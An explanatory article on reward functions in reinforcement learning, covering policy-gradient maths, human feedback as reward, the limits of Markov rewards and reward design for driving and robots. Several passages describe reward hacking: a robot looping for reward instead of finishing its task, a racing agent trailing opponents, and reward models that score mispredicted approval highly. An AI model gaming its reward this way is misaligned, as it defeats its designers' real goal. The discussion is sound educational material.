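# Reward functions in reinforcement learning: what they can express, and how human feedback is used as reward

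## What a reward function is and why almost anything can serve as one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to earn a high total reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what the agent does or to the situation it reaches. The agent tries different actions and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward, without being told the correct actions in advance. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots, with rewards as different as the result of a game of Go and a person's opinion of a paragraph.

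### The vocabulary, on a robot and a door

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, three steps from a door, and its designer wants it to go to the door. The state is the robot's situation, which here is just its distance from the door. The robot's possible actions are to step forward, step back or stand still. The policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A policy usually gives each action a probability, such as 60% for stepping forward and 20% for each of the other two. The designer gives a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for everything else. The attempt, called an episode, ends when the robot reaches the door.

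The robot learns to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Standing still for five steps first would reduce the return to about 0.48. With a factor of 1, both would give the same return, so the robot would have no reason to hurry. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward would count, so the robot would have no reason to take the first two steps.

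The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's current policy. Suppose the robot has half learned its task. One step from the door it always steps in, but two steps away it is equally likely to step forward or stand still. Stepping forward from there is worth 0.9, and the value of being two steps away, averaged over the robot's random choices, is about 0.82. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state, so stepping forward has an advantage of about +0.08 and standing still one of about −0.08. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating such differences and making the better action more likely.

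The robot's reward is also Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier history. Most of the standard theory assumes Markov rewards.

### Why learning needs the number and not the formula

The freedom to use nearly anything as a reward comes from how the learning algorithm uses it, and a few lines of algebra are enough to see this. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the policy (in a neural network, its weights), τ for one complete attempt, P(τ; θ) for the probability of that attempt under the policy, and R(τ) for its return. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, a sum over all possible attempts:

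J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

Training climbs the gradient of J, the direction in which small changes to θ raise it fastest. Changing the parameters changes how often an attempt happens, not what that attempt earns, so the gradient falls on P alone:

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ)

Since ∇P = P ∇log P, this is the same as

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)

The last line is an average over attempts, each weighted by how often the agent makes it. The agent can therefore estimate it by making N attempts and averaging. The log-probability of an attempt splits into the log-probabilities of the agent's own choices and those of the world's responses, and the second group does not contain θ and drops out. With π for the policy, that leaves

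∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where i runs over attempts and t over the steps within each. The return appears here only as a number, for behaviour the agent actually tried. Its derivative appears nowhere, and neither does the rule that produced it. The one thing that must have a derivative is the policy, which the designer built.

Williams (1992) published this kind of update as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, every weight changes by a learning rate times (r − b) times the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen output. Here r is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, that must not depend on the output just chosen. Williams proved that the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. He also gave a version for episodes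 with a single reward at the end.

Suppose the robot is one step from the door and has a single move. One weight sets its probability of stepping forward, currently 0.5, and otherwise it stands still. For a logistic unit, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 if it steps forward and −0.5 if it stands still. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, stepping forward earns 1 and raises the weight by 0.05, while standing still earns 0 and changes nothing, so the average change is 0.025. With a baseline of 0.5, stepping forward raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and standing still raises it by 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.025. The average change is the same, but the change no longer varies with the robot's action. These results are the same whether the reward of 1 comes from a switch on the door frame or from a person watching through a window.

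The same estimator is used outside reinforcement learning, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists its conditions. The cost function can be anything that can be evaluated, including a simulator or another black box, but the distribution that generates the samples must be differentiable in its parameters. Q-learning, the other classic family of methods besides policy gradients, also uses the reward only as a number, which it adds into a running estimate of each action's value.

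Training on a differentiable loss has stricter requirements than training on a reward. To train an image classifier, engineers write a formula for how far the network's output y is from the right answer, then apply the chain rule: ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y × ∂y/∂θ. The first factor exists only if the loss changes smoothly with the output. A test suite that reports "pass" or "fail" on a piece of code has no useful derivative with respect to the code's characters, so it cannot serve directly as this kind of loss, but it can serve as a reward without modification. Supervised learning also needs examples to copy. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main limit of supervised learning, because the quantity and quality of the human examples bound what the agent can learn, whereas an agent learning by trial and error can in principle do better than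 the examples.

Almost anything can serve as a reward, but a reward gives less information than the derivative of a loss. The derivative gives a direction of improvement for every output, while a reward gives one number for an attempt that may have involved thousands of choices, so learning from a reward usually takes more attempts. Sutton et al. (1999) wrote that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that also learn a value function, and that using a value function to reduce the noise appears to be essential for rapid learning.

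### What can supply the number, and what it must still satisfy

Some of the sources in use, or proposed:

- A game score. A Go program can receive its reward for winning and for nothing else.
- A test suite. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal essay, gives the example of *Experience Is More Than Reward*'s coding agent, which runs its program and checks whether the tests pass.
- A sensor, real or simulated. In a common simulated walking task, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the reward combines staying upright, moving forward and a penalty for effort.
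- A language model's verdict. Researchers have used such models to write reward functions and to judge behaviour, and have used models that handle both images and text to score how closely a scene matches a written description of the task.
- A person's keypress, or a drag of the mouse. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, let people send a simulated robot any value between −1 and 1 at any moment.

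A person can provide reward without watching all the time. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, and suggests in a footnote that a person could measure cleanliness by inspecting the kitchen occasionally. A later essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), includes rewards based on people's reports of their own experience, such as whether a cake was tasty, how tired they feel after exercise, or how bad a headache is. A report on the cake differs from a judge's opinion of the recipe because it comes from someone who has eaten the cake. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". Some goals are hard to express as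 a single number, whatever its source.

The reward must be a single number, so if a designer cares about speed, safety and electricity use, someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The simplest way is to fix the weights in a weighted sum, and the algorithm will accept any weights.

The learning algorithm also has to match each reward to the behaviour it was meant for. This is easy when a program computes the reward at each step, but harder when a person supplies it, because people react late and do not always say what they are reacting to. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports this problem in a software agent that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. The agent, also called Cobot, chose an action of its own every few minutes, and the system credited any reward or punishment that arrived before the next action to the latest one. But Cobot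 also replied to users who addressed it, and when some of them rewarded or punished a reply, the learning algorithm credited that feedback to an unrelated action, which added noise.

Finally, the agent must be able to increase its reward by trial and error in the time available. A reward of 1 for typing the correct eight-digit code is well defined but nearly useless, since random typing succeeds once in a hundred million attempts. Until the first success, every return and every update is 0. Yu and colleagues note the same weakness in rewards given only for reaching a goal state. A common remedy is to reward closeness to the goal instead, which lets the agent learn before it first succeeds but requires a measure of distance that tracks real progress.

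Changing rewards make this harder still. Williams's proof assumes that the same behaviour always draws rewards from the same distribution, but people's responses change over time. Average reward, the usual measure of success, was misleading for Cobot because it fell over the five months of training even though Cobot had learned the preferences of its most committed trainers. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to users' tastes drifting as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback.

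### Task objective and learning objective

The robot's reward is separate from what its designer wants. The task objective is what the designer or trainer wants done, while the learning objective is the quantity that training maximises. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, draw this distinction for agents that people train by hand. They stress that it creates two levels of performance, so an agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task objective.

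Knox and Stone give the example of a trainer who wants a robot to come to her, rewards every action that fits this aim, and withholds reward from the rest. In the corridor, the robot would get +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for anything else, and the episode would end at the door. When the robot is one step away, it can take that step for +1 and finish, or it can step back for 0, step forward for +1, and repeat this forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth about 4.7 and finishing is worth 1. The loop is worth more than finishing at any discount factor above roughly 0.62. Knox and Stone call this the problem of positive circuits. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that earns positive total reward each time round, so the agent may repeat it and never finish the task.

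The learning algorithm is working correctly. The robot is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that fails the task objective. A weaker learner that never found the backward step would look better trained than a thorough one, so improving the algorithm can make the robot worse at its job. The designer's first reward, 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, contains no such loop, but the robot learns nothing from it until it happens to reach the door. Designers often face this trade-off between a reward that guides the robot and one that is hard to exploit.

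### How human feedback enters

Human judgement can enter the reward by three routes, and they fail differently.

The simplest way to use human feedback is directly as the reward. Cobot, an agent in LambdaMOO, learned this way from users who typed "reward" or "punish". It also treated customary gestures such as "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. An agent trained like this can learn only as fast as people respond. Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative during the experiment and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty.

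Another way to use human feedback is to train a model to predict it and use the predictions as the reward. Knox and Stone's agents do this with a trainer's numerical rewards, using their earlier TAMER framework, and chatbot developers do it with people's choices between alternative answers. The model can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. But the agent is now trained on predicted judgements rather than actual ones, so it can get high rewards for behaviour that the model wrongly predicts people would approve of.

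Human feedback can also be one term among several in a reward function. In the simulated kitchen that Thomaz and colleagues built, the program gave a reward of −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven, and a person supplied the rest. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes a proposed health assistant that would combine a user's stated wish to stay fit with vital signs and other health measurements, and adjust the mixture as the user responds. The measurements can provide a reward when the user is silent or inattentive. Somebody has to choose the weights, which determine whether the user's feedback or the heart-rate reading counts for more when they conflict.

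People's feedback was used as reward long before today's chatbots. Cobot began learning from LambdaMOO's users in May 2000 and over five months collected feedback from 254 of them, most of whom gave very little. One user supplied 594 of the 3,171 feedback events, and for this user Cobot learned to start a favourite word game with probability 0.99, compared with one in nine by chance. Thomaz and colleagues then studied how ordinary people give rewards by asking 18 participants to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Seventeen succeeded, but nearly 70% of the rewards were positive, and many participants tried to use them to show the robot what to do next, which the algorithm could not interpret. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009 and in 2014 published the first systematic comparison of learning objectives for human reward. At that time, agents were still mostly learning grid worlds,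 Tetris and simple robot tasks. The move to language came with reward models trained on people's preferences. Yu and colleagues credit InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, with establishing reinforcement learning as a way to make language models follow human intent. They place OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which became strong reasoners through large-scale reinforcement learning, in the same line of work.

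## Which goals a reward can express and which it cannot

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. If this is true, some reward can capture any goal a designer has. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to make the hypothesis's wording precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues made a related claim about the abilities an agent would develop in pursuing a reward, rather than about which goals a reward can express. They wrote that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward".

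John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that anyone who accepts both this definition and Sutton's hypothesis should conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and his co-authors in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the reply uses qualitative arguments and biological evidence to show that important aspects of intelligence need several separate rewards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) cites the reply for the argument that using a single number as the reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

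This dispute is hard to settle without defining "goal". Suppose a goal is a single desired policy, with a fixed action for every state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that the hypothesis is then true, because the designer can set the reward to +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. But a designer who already knows the right action in every state has little need for a learning agent.

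### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, replace the single desired policy with three richer definitions of a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The designer divides all deterministic policies into good and bad.
- An ordering of policies. The designer ranks some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and may leave others unranked.
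- An ordering of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. The designer might want the agent to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a halfway point in under twenty.

These definitions let the designer distinguish between failures. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, the instruction "reach the goal quickly" alone gives no reason to prefer an agent that stands still forever over one that walks into the fire.

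By their definition, a reward expresses a task if the expected returns from the starting state match the designer's division or ranking. For a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must be optimal and all others must be worse. The definition doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, which shaping rewards are meant to improve.

### A goal that needs memory

A shop has a sign that can glow green or blue. Day and night alternate whatever the sign does. The owner has no favourite colour but wants the same one by day and by night. With day and night as the states and green and blue as the actions, there are four deterministic policies. Two meet the owner's goal (green–green and blue–blue) and two do not (green–blue and blue–green).

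A Markov reward gives one number to each pair of state and action. Write D(green) for the discounted total that the sign earns over all its days by glowing green, N(green) for the total over all its nights, and likewise for blue. The daytime colour has no effect on what the sign earns at night, so the values add:

V(green, green) = D(green) + N(green)

V(blue, blue) = D(blue) + N(blue)

V(green, blue) = D(green) + N(blue)

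V(blue, green) = D(blue) + N(green)

The two matching policies have the same total value as the two mixed ones, because the values in each pair sum to the same four terms. If both matching policies are optimal, with value V*, the values of the mixed ones also sum to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both equal V* and are optimal too. This holds for every choice of rewards and every discount factor. For the same reason, no reward can meet even the looser standard that the acceptable policies only have higher value than the unacceptable ones.

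The owner could reward green. But if she later subtracts the cost of electricity from the reward, the sign may stay green even when blue is cheaper, although she would have been happy with either color.

The sign has no memory of the last colour it showed. Suppose the state includes that colour, so that "night" splits into "night after green" and "night after blue". The owner can then give a reward of 1 whenever the sign repeats its last colour and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sign that never changes colour gets 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of 9. A sign that changes colour every time gets a return of 0, and even one change loses at least one reward. Always showing green and always showing blue are now the only optimal behaviours. The reward is still Markov because the last colour is part of the state.

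Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. They also describe a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, though any direction will do. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures. The shop sign example shows this for all three. The owner's goal is a set of acceptable policies. It becomes an ordering of policies if she ranks the matching pair above the mixed pair. The same arithmetic applies if she ranks the four possible runs of one day and one night.

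The theorem shows only that such tasks exist in some environments. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding in every finite environment, which is too strong. With one state and two actions, for example, a reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

### Finding the reward when there is one

For a small, fully known environment, a designer can check by computer whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The unknown rewards therefore enter only linearly, and linear programming can search for them. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure of Abel and colleagues has four steps:

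1. Compute the discounted visits for each acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least a margin ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

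For the shop sign, the fringe consists of the two mixed policies, and the largest possible margin is 0.

The procedure runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any real value. If rewards must come from a fixed list of values, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The procedure also needs a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. A designer who has both would rarely need reinforcement learning, so the procedure is more useful for testing a small model of a task than for writing a real robot's reward.

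Abel and colleagues tested whether a reward could express random sets of acceptable policies, using 200 sets for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real designers do not choose goals at random, so the exact shares mean little, but the trend fits the shop sign example, where the two acceptable policies differ in every state.

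Even a goal that a reward can express can need a different reward from the obvious one. Another experiment used a grid where the agent's moves went sideways 35% of the time, and only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious near a fire. With the computed reward, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

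Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies in the same order as the designer does. Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards cannot meet this standard for most goals in three common families.

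Some goals combine several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if no weighted sum of these rewards reproduces the designer's ordering of policies, no single reward can. A company that combines several reward signals for its chatbot using fixed weights is pursuing a goal that a single reward can express.

Suppose a parent has an hour to help two children with homework and wants the child who gets less help to get as much as possible. The best split is 30 minutes each. If the parent instead maximises a weighted sum of the children's minutes, the best choice under unequal weights is to give one child the whole hour, while equal weights make 60 and 0 score the same as 30 and 30. Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem also rules out using a single reward to express strict priorities, the number of thresholds a policy meets, or the goal of maximising one reward subject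 to a minimum on another. Even a plain sum of rewards may be impossible to express as a single reward if its parts have different discount factors, as Skalse and Abate report from work by Pitis and colleagues (2022).

Another family of goals involves attitudes to risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Economists model this with a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. If utility is the square root of the amount received, the certain sum has a utility of 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of 707.

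Rewarding the agent with the square root of each payment does not give it the square root of the total, because rewards are added up step by step. Two payments of $450,000 would earn the agent 671 each, or 1,342 together, while a single payment of $900,000 would earn it 949, even though the saver ends up equally rich. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, each return is an affine transformation of the other. A designer who wants to keep the same ranking can therefore only multiply the return by a positive number and add a constant, which rules out taking its square root.

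The last family is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is telling a robot vacuum cleaner never to go anywhere it cannot get back from. In one known house, the designer can list the steps that are too high for the robot to climb and penalise going down them, but that list would be wrong in a house with different steps. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task always has an equivalent reward in a single environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the task does not really depend on the environment.

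Designers have good reason to want such goals. An agent that stays away from places where an accident could easily happen may be safer than one that only avoids accidents, for example if its training simulator underestimated the danger. Reinforcement learning in a wider sense can also handle some goals in each of the three families, using specialised algorithms that need more than one ordinary reward.

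### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues start from the other end and ask what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent can experience. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. A Markov reward captures the goal exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms:

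- Completeness: of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
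- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

All but temporal indifference come from the theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Those four axioms guarantee a numerical utility for every history, and the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step. But that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. Temporal indifference removes this dependence, and the utility of a step t followed by a history h becomes

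u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. With a fixed discount factor, reward can express even fewer goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise found that reward may need a second signal, which multiplies later rewards.

The failing goals do not all break the same axiom.

| Goal | What it breaks | Why |
|---|---|---|
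| The same colour by day and by night | Temporal indifference | After a green day the owner prefers a green night, and after a blue day a blue one. A factor from 0 to 1 can weaken a preference but not reverse it. |
| As much help as possible for the child who gets less | Independence | Giving either child the whole hour is equally bad, but a coin toss between the two gives each child 30 minutes on average, which the goal ranks higher. |
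| Safety before everything else | Continuity | Any chance of disaster, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one, so no gamble breaks even. |
| Justice and mercy, for someone who refuses to compare them | Completeness | Having no preference is different from being indifferent. |
| Always being able to get back | No axiom, but the definition of a goal | A history contains what the agent did, not what it could have done. |

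Goals that limit an average violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a courier wants to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than 10 minutes late. Route A earns $60 a day and is 10 minutes late, and route B earns $100 a day and is 20 minutes late. Only A meets the limit, so the courier prefers it. Then roadworks close both routes on a random half of days, leaving only route C, which earns $40 a day and is always on time. Over all days, B now averages $70 and 10 minutes late, which meets the limit, while A averages only $50, so the courier prefers B. This reversal violates independence because C replaced both routes on the same days.

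Different forms of risk aversion can break different axioms. The saver with the square-root curve breaks temporal indifference because her earlier earnings can reverse her choice. She takes the certain $900,000 when she has nothing in the bank, but with $10 million already saved she takes the gamble, which scores 3,313 against 3,302 for the certain sum.

Bowling and colleagues also classify a penalty on variance as a violation of temporal indifference. In their example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. With a heavy enough penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The agent must remember the first reward to do this, so adding that reward to the state solves the example. But adding memory does not work for variance penalties in general, because they also break independence. A large penalty ranks a guaranteed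 1 above a guaranteed 0, but a guaranteed 0 above a coin toss between the two. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also traces the problem with risk-sensitive goals to independence.

One of the counterexamples from 2021 matters less in practice. In it, the designer accepts only one of two policies that differ solely in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favor one over the other, because both produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, and a designer seems to lose nothing as a result.

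The axioms apply to the goal, not to the agent's behaviour or its designer's psychology. Human choices often violate the classical axioms, but Bowling and colleagues argue that a person can still state a goal rationally. Their argument is weaker when the reward comes from people's raw judgements, because nobody has first made those judgements consistent. Skalse and Abate note that most methods that learn a reward from human data assume that a Markov reward fits.

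### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add memory to the state, which lets standard algorithms run unchanged. This works for the shop sign. It also works for the saver if the state includes her wealth so far and the reward is the increase in the square root of that wealth. Without discounting, those increases add up to the right total. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work in which Ávila Pires and colleagues use a similar running total for goals such as keeping a total within a range.

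Adding history to the state makes the state space larger. If there are four actions to choose from, remembering the last ten multiplies the number of states by about a million. With the full history in the state, the agent never visits the same state twice and has to generalise from similar situations.

A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. It records only as much of the past as the task needs. In the mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent must collect ore and take it to a market in a prescribed order, avoiding traps, and it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. If a map has 100 squares and the machine has four stages, there are 400 combined states, and the reward is Markov again over those states.

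Someone has to write the reward machine or learn it from data, and the events that move it between stages must be detectable. Ordinary reward machines produce only fixed rewards, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, though the 2025 paper's stochastic version can. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier, more flexible design whose rules and rewards could depend on the whole trajectory, because suitable reward functions of that kind would make the machine unnecessary.

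Constraints suit goals with a real limit, such as a budget. The designer keeps one main reward and sets limits on the expected totals of other rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, Miura (2022) proved that constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in strictly more cases than a Markov reward can. But a limit on an average allows individual breaches. Before the roadworks, the courier's best plan is to toss a coin each morning between B and C, which earns $70 on average but makes the courier 20 minutes late on about half the days. So the best policy may need to be random, and it may depend on where the agent starts. With an ordinary reward, at least one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

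Vector rewards give each objective its own number, and the designer specifies how to compare them. Shakerinava and colleagues study strict priority, where the agent compares the first number and uses the next only to break a tie. They show that if one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration, and the preferences are otherwise well behaved, two numbers are enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward given safety. With strict priority, unlike with constraints, there is still a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, under a condition similar to the usual requirement that the discount factor be below 1.

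Under strict priority, however, a delivery robot that puts safety first will stay in the depot if every trip carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that the optimisation remains difficult. Some earlier algorithms relax the strict priority by letting each objective fall slightly short of its best value.

A large penalty can often substitute for strict priority. If the penalty for an accident is 1,000,000, an agent that stands to gain 1 will accept any risk of an accident below one in a million. If the environment has no risks that small, the penalty has the same effect as strict priority for that choice, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure of this.

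More expressive ways to represent goals are usually harder to optimise. Abel and Ho list eleven and rate eight of them as more expressive than a Markov reward. Markov rewards remain the standard largely because they suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

### A test for a goal

A designer can apply these results with a few questions before writing any code.

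1. Is a hybrid of two acceptable behaviours also acceptable? Take two acceptable policies that visit the same states, and use the actions of one in some states and of the other in the rest. Any Markov reward that makes both originals optimal makes the hybrid optimal too. If the hybrid is unacceptable, add memory to the state or use a reward machine.
2. Would the total earned so far change the right choice between a safe option and a gamble? If so, include the running total in the state.
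3. How much of one objective is worth a unit of another? If there is a steady answer, use a weighted sum. If the goal is a limit on an average, use a constraint. If no amount is enough, use strict priority, or set a finite penalty and check that, for every risk the agent could take, the penalty multiplied by the added probability of disaster exceeds the gain.
4. Does the goal contain words such as "able to" or "could"? If so, list the states concerned, and redo the list whenever the environment changes.
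5. Does the reward rank the failures correctly? Write down three bad runs in order of badness and compute their returns. If the order comes out wrong, an imperfectly trained agent may settle on the worst of them.

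## Writing a reward in code or in words

A designer whose goal passes these tests still has to write the reward. For a game-playing program, a walking robot or a self-driving car, this usually means a few lines of code that add up several terms, each multiplied by a weight. The designer decides which outcomes to measure, how much each one counts, when an episode ends and how steeply to discount later rewards. Most designers also add hints to speed up learning. A mistake in any of these choices can make bad behaviour optimal.

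### Which outcomes to measure

The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning give almost the same advice: reward the outcome you want, not the behaviour you expect to produce it. In Go the outcome is easy to state, but Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that AlphaGo's developers still needed a rule set that gives every finished game a computable score, because the rule sets people play by disagree in rare cases.

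A reward for driving is much harder to write. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of outcome that matter: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. If the reward leaves one out, the agent isn't rewarded for handling it well. A car rewarded for progress but not for comfort, for example, may accelerate and brake harshly. If two terms overlap, the reward counts the same thing twice, as when a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count the damage to the car.

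Even progress is hard to define. Suppose the reward is the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its bookings but completes the rest both average 0.5 per trip. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. Official safety statistics cover too little to solve the problem. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive between disengagements, when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions.

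A reward that measures something close to the goal can teach unwanted behavior, as it did with Sony's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo. The agent earned reward for its speed around the track, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing traction. It learned to follow opponents that were fast enough, collecting the reward for speed without risking a crash. Mathewson recounts that the team then added a reward for overtaking.

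### How much each outcome counts

Suppose a car's reward is +1 for each kilometre and −100 for each crash, and the car can keep driving after a crash. The agent will accept a crash if it gains more than 100 extra kilometres. Driving 1,000 km with five crashes gives a reward of 500, which is more than the 450 it would get for driving 450 km without crashing.

If a crash ends the trip instead, the weights can still be badly wrong. A parked car earns 0, while a car that crashes halfway through a 300 km trip earns 150 − 100 = 50, so a guaranteed crash earns more than staying parked. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving, studied ten in detail, and made this comparison for the nine that gave enough information. In seven of the nine, crashing halfway had a higher return than staying parked.

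Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. On a 10 km trip with the weights above, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, so driving breaks even with parking at 9.5 successful trips per crash. That is 95 km of successful trips plus 5 km of the failed one, or one crash every 100 km. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but neither point comes close to explaining so large a gap.

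A small crash penalty can help early in training, when the agent crashes constantly. With a realistic penalty, the agent may learn to stay still and never discover how to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the agent improves.

One way to find that true value is to express every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would cost $11.60. Fuel, repairs and fines already have prices, but time in prison and a passenger's fear are harder to price.

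Another way to set the weights is to ask the designer to compare outcomes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats each answer as a limit on the possible weights. If the designer would give up 50,000 km of driving to avoid one crash, the crash penalty must be more than 50,000 times the reward per kilometre. If she would not give up 10 million km, the penalty must be less than 10 million times that reward. Further questions narrow the range. This works only if her answers are consistent, and people are often bad at judging very small risks.

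### When the episode ends

Suppose a delivery robot gets −1 for every step, to make it hurry, and −20 for a crash, which ends the episode. With 50 steps to go and no discounting, finishing the delivery gives a total reward of −50, while crashing immediately gives −20. Crashing immediately gives a higher total reward whenever the robot is more than 20 steps from its destination. The crash penalty is 20 times the step penalty, but crashing also avoids the penalties for all the remaining steps.

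The designer can make the penalty larger than the total reward the robot would lose over the steps of the longest possible delivery, or deduct reward for the steps it had left. Making the step reward positive creates the opposite problem, because the robot would then do best by never arriving. A positive step reward works well in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, because the goal is to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

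The length of a step matters too. If an engineer makes the robot choose an action every tenth of a second instead of every second, the same delivery takes 500 steps, and the step penalties add up to 500. A crash penalty of 100, which was large enough before, is now too small.

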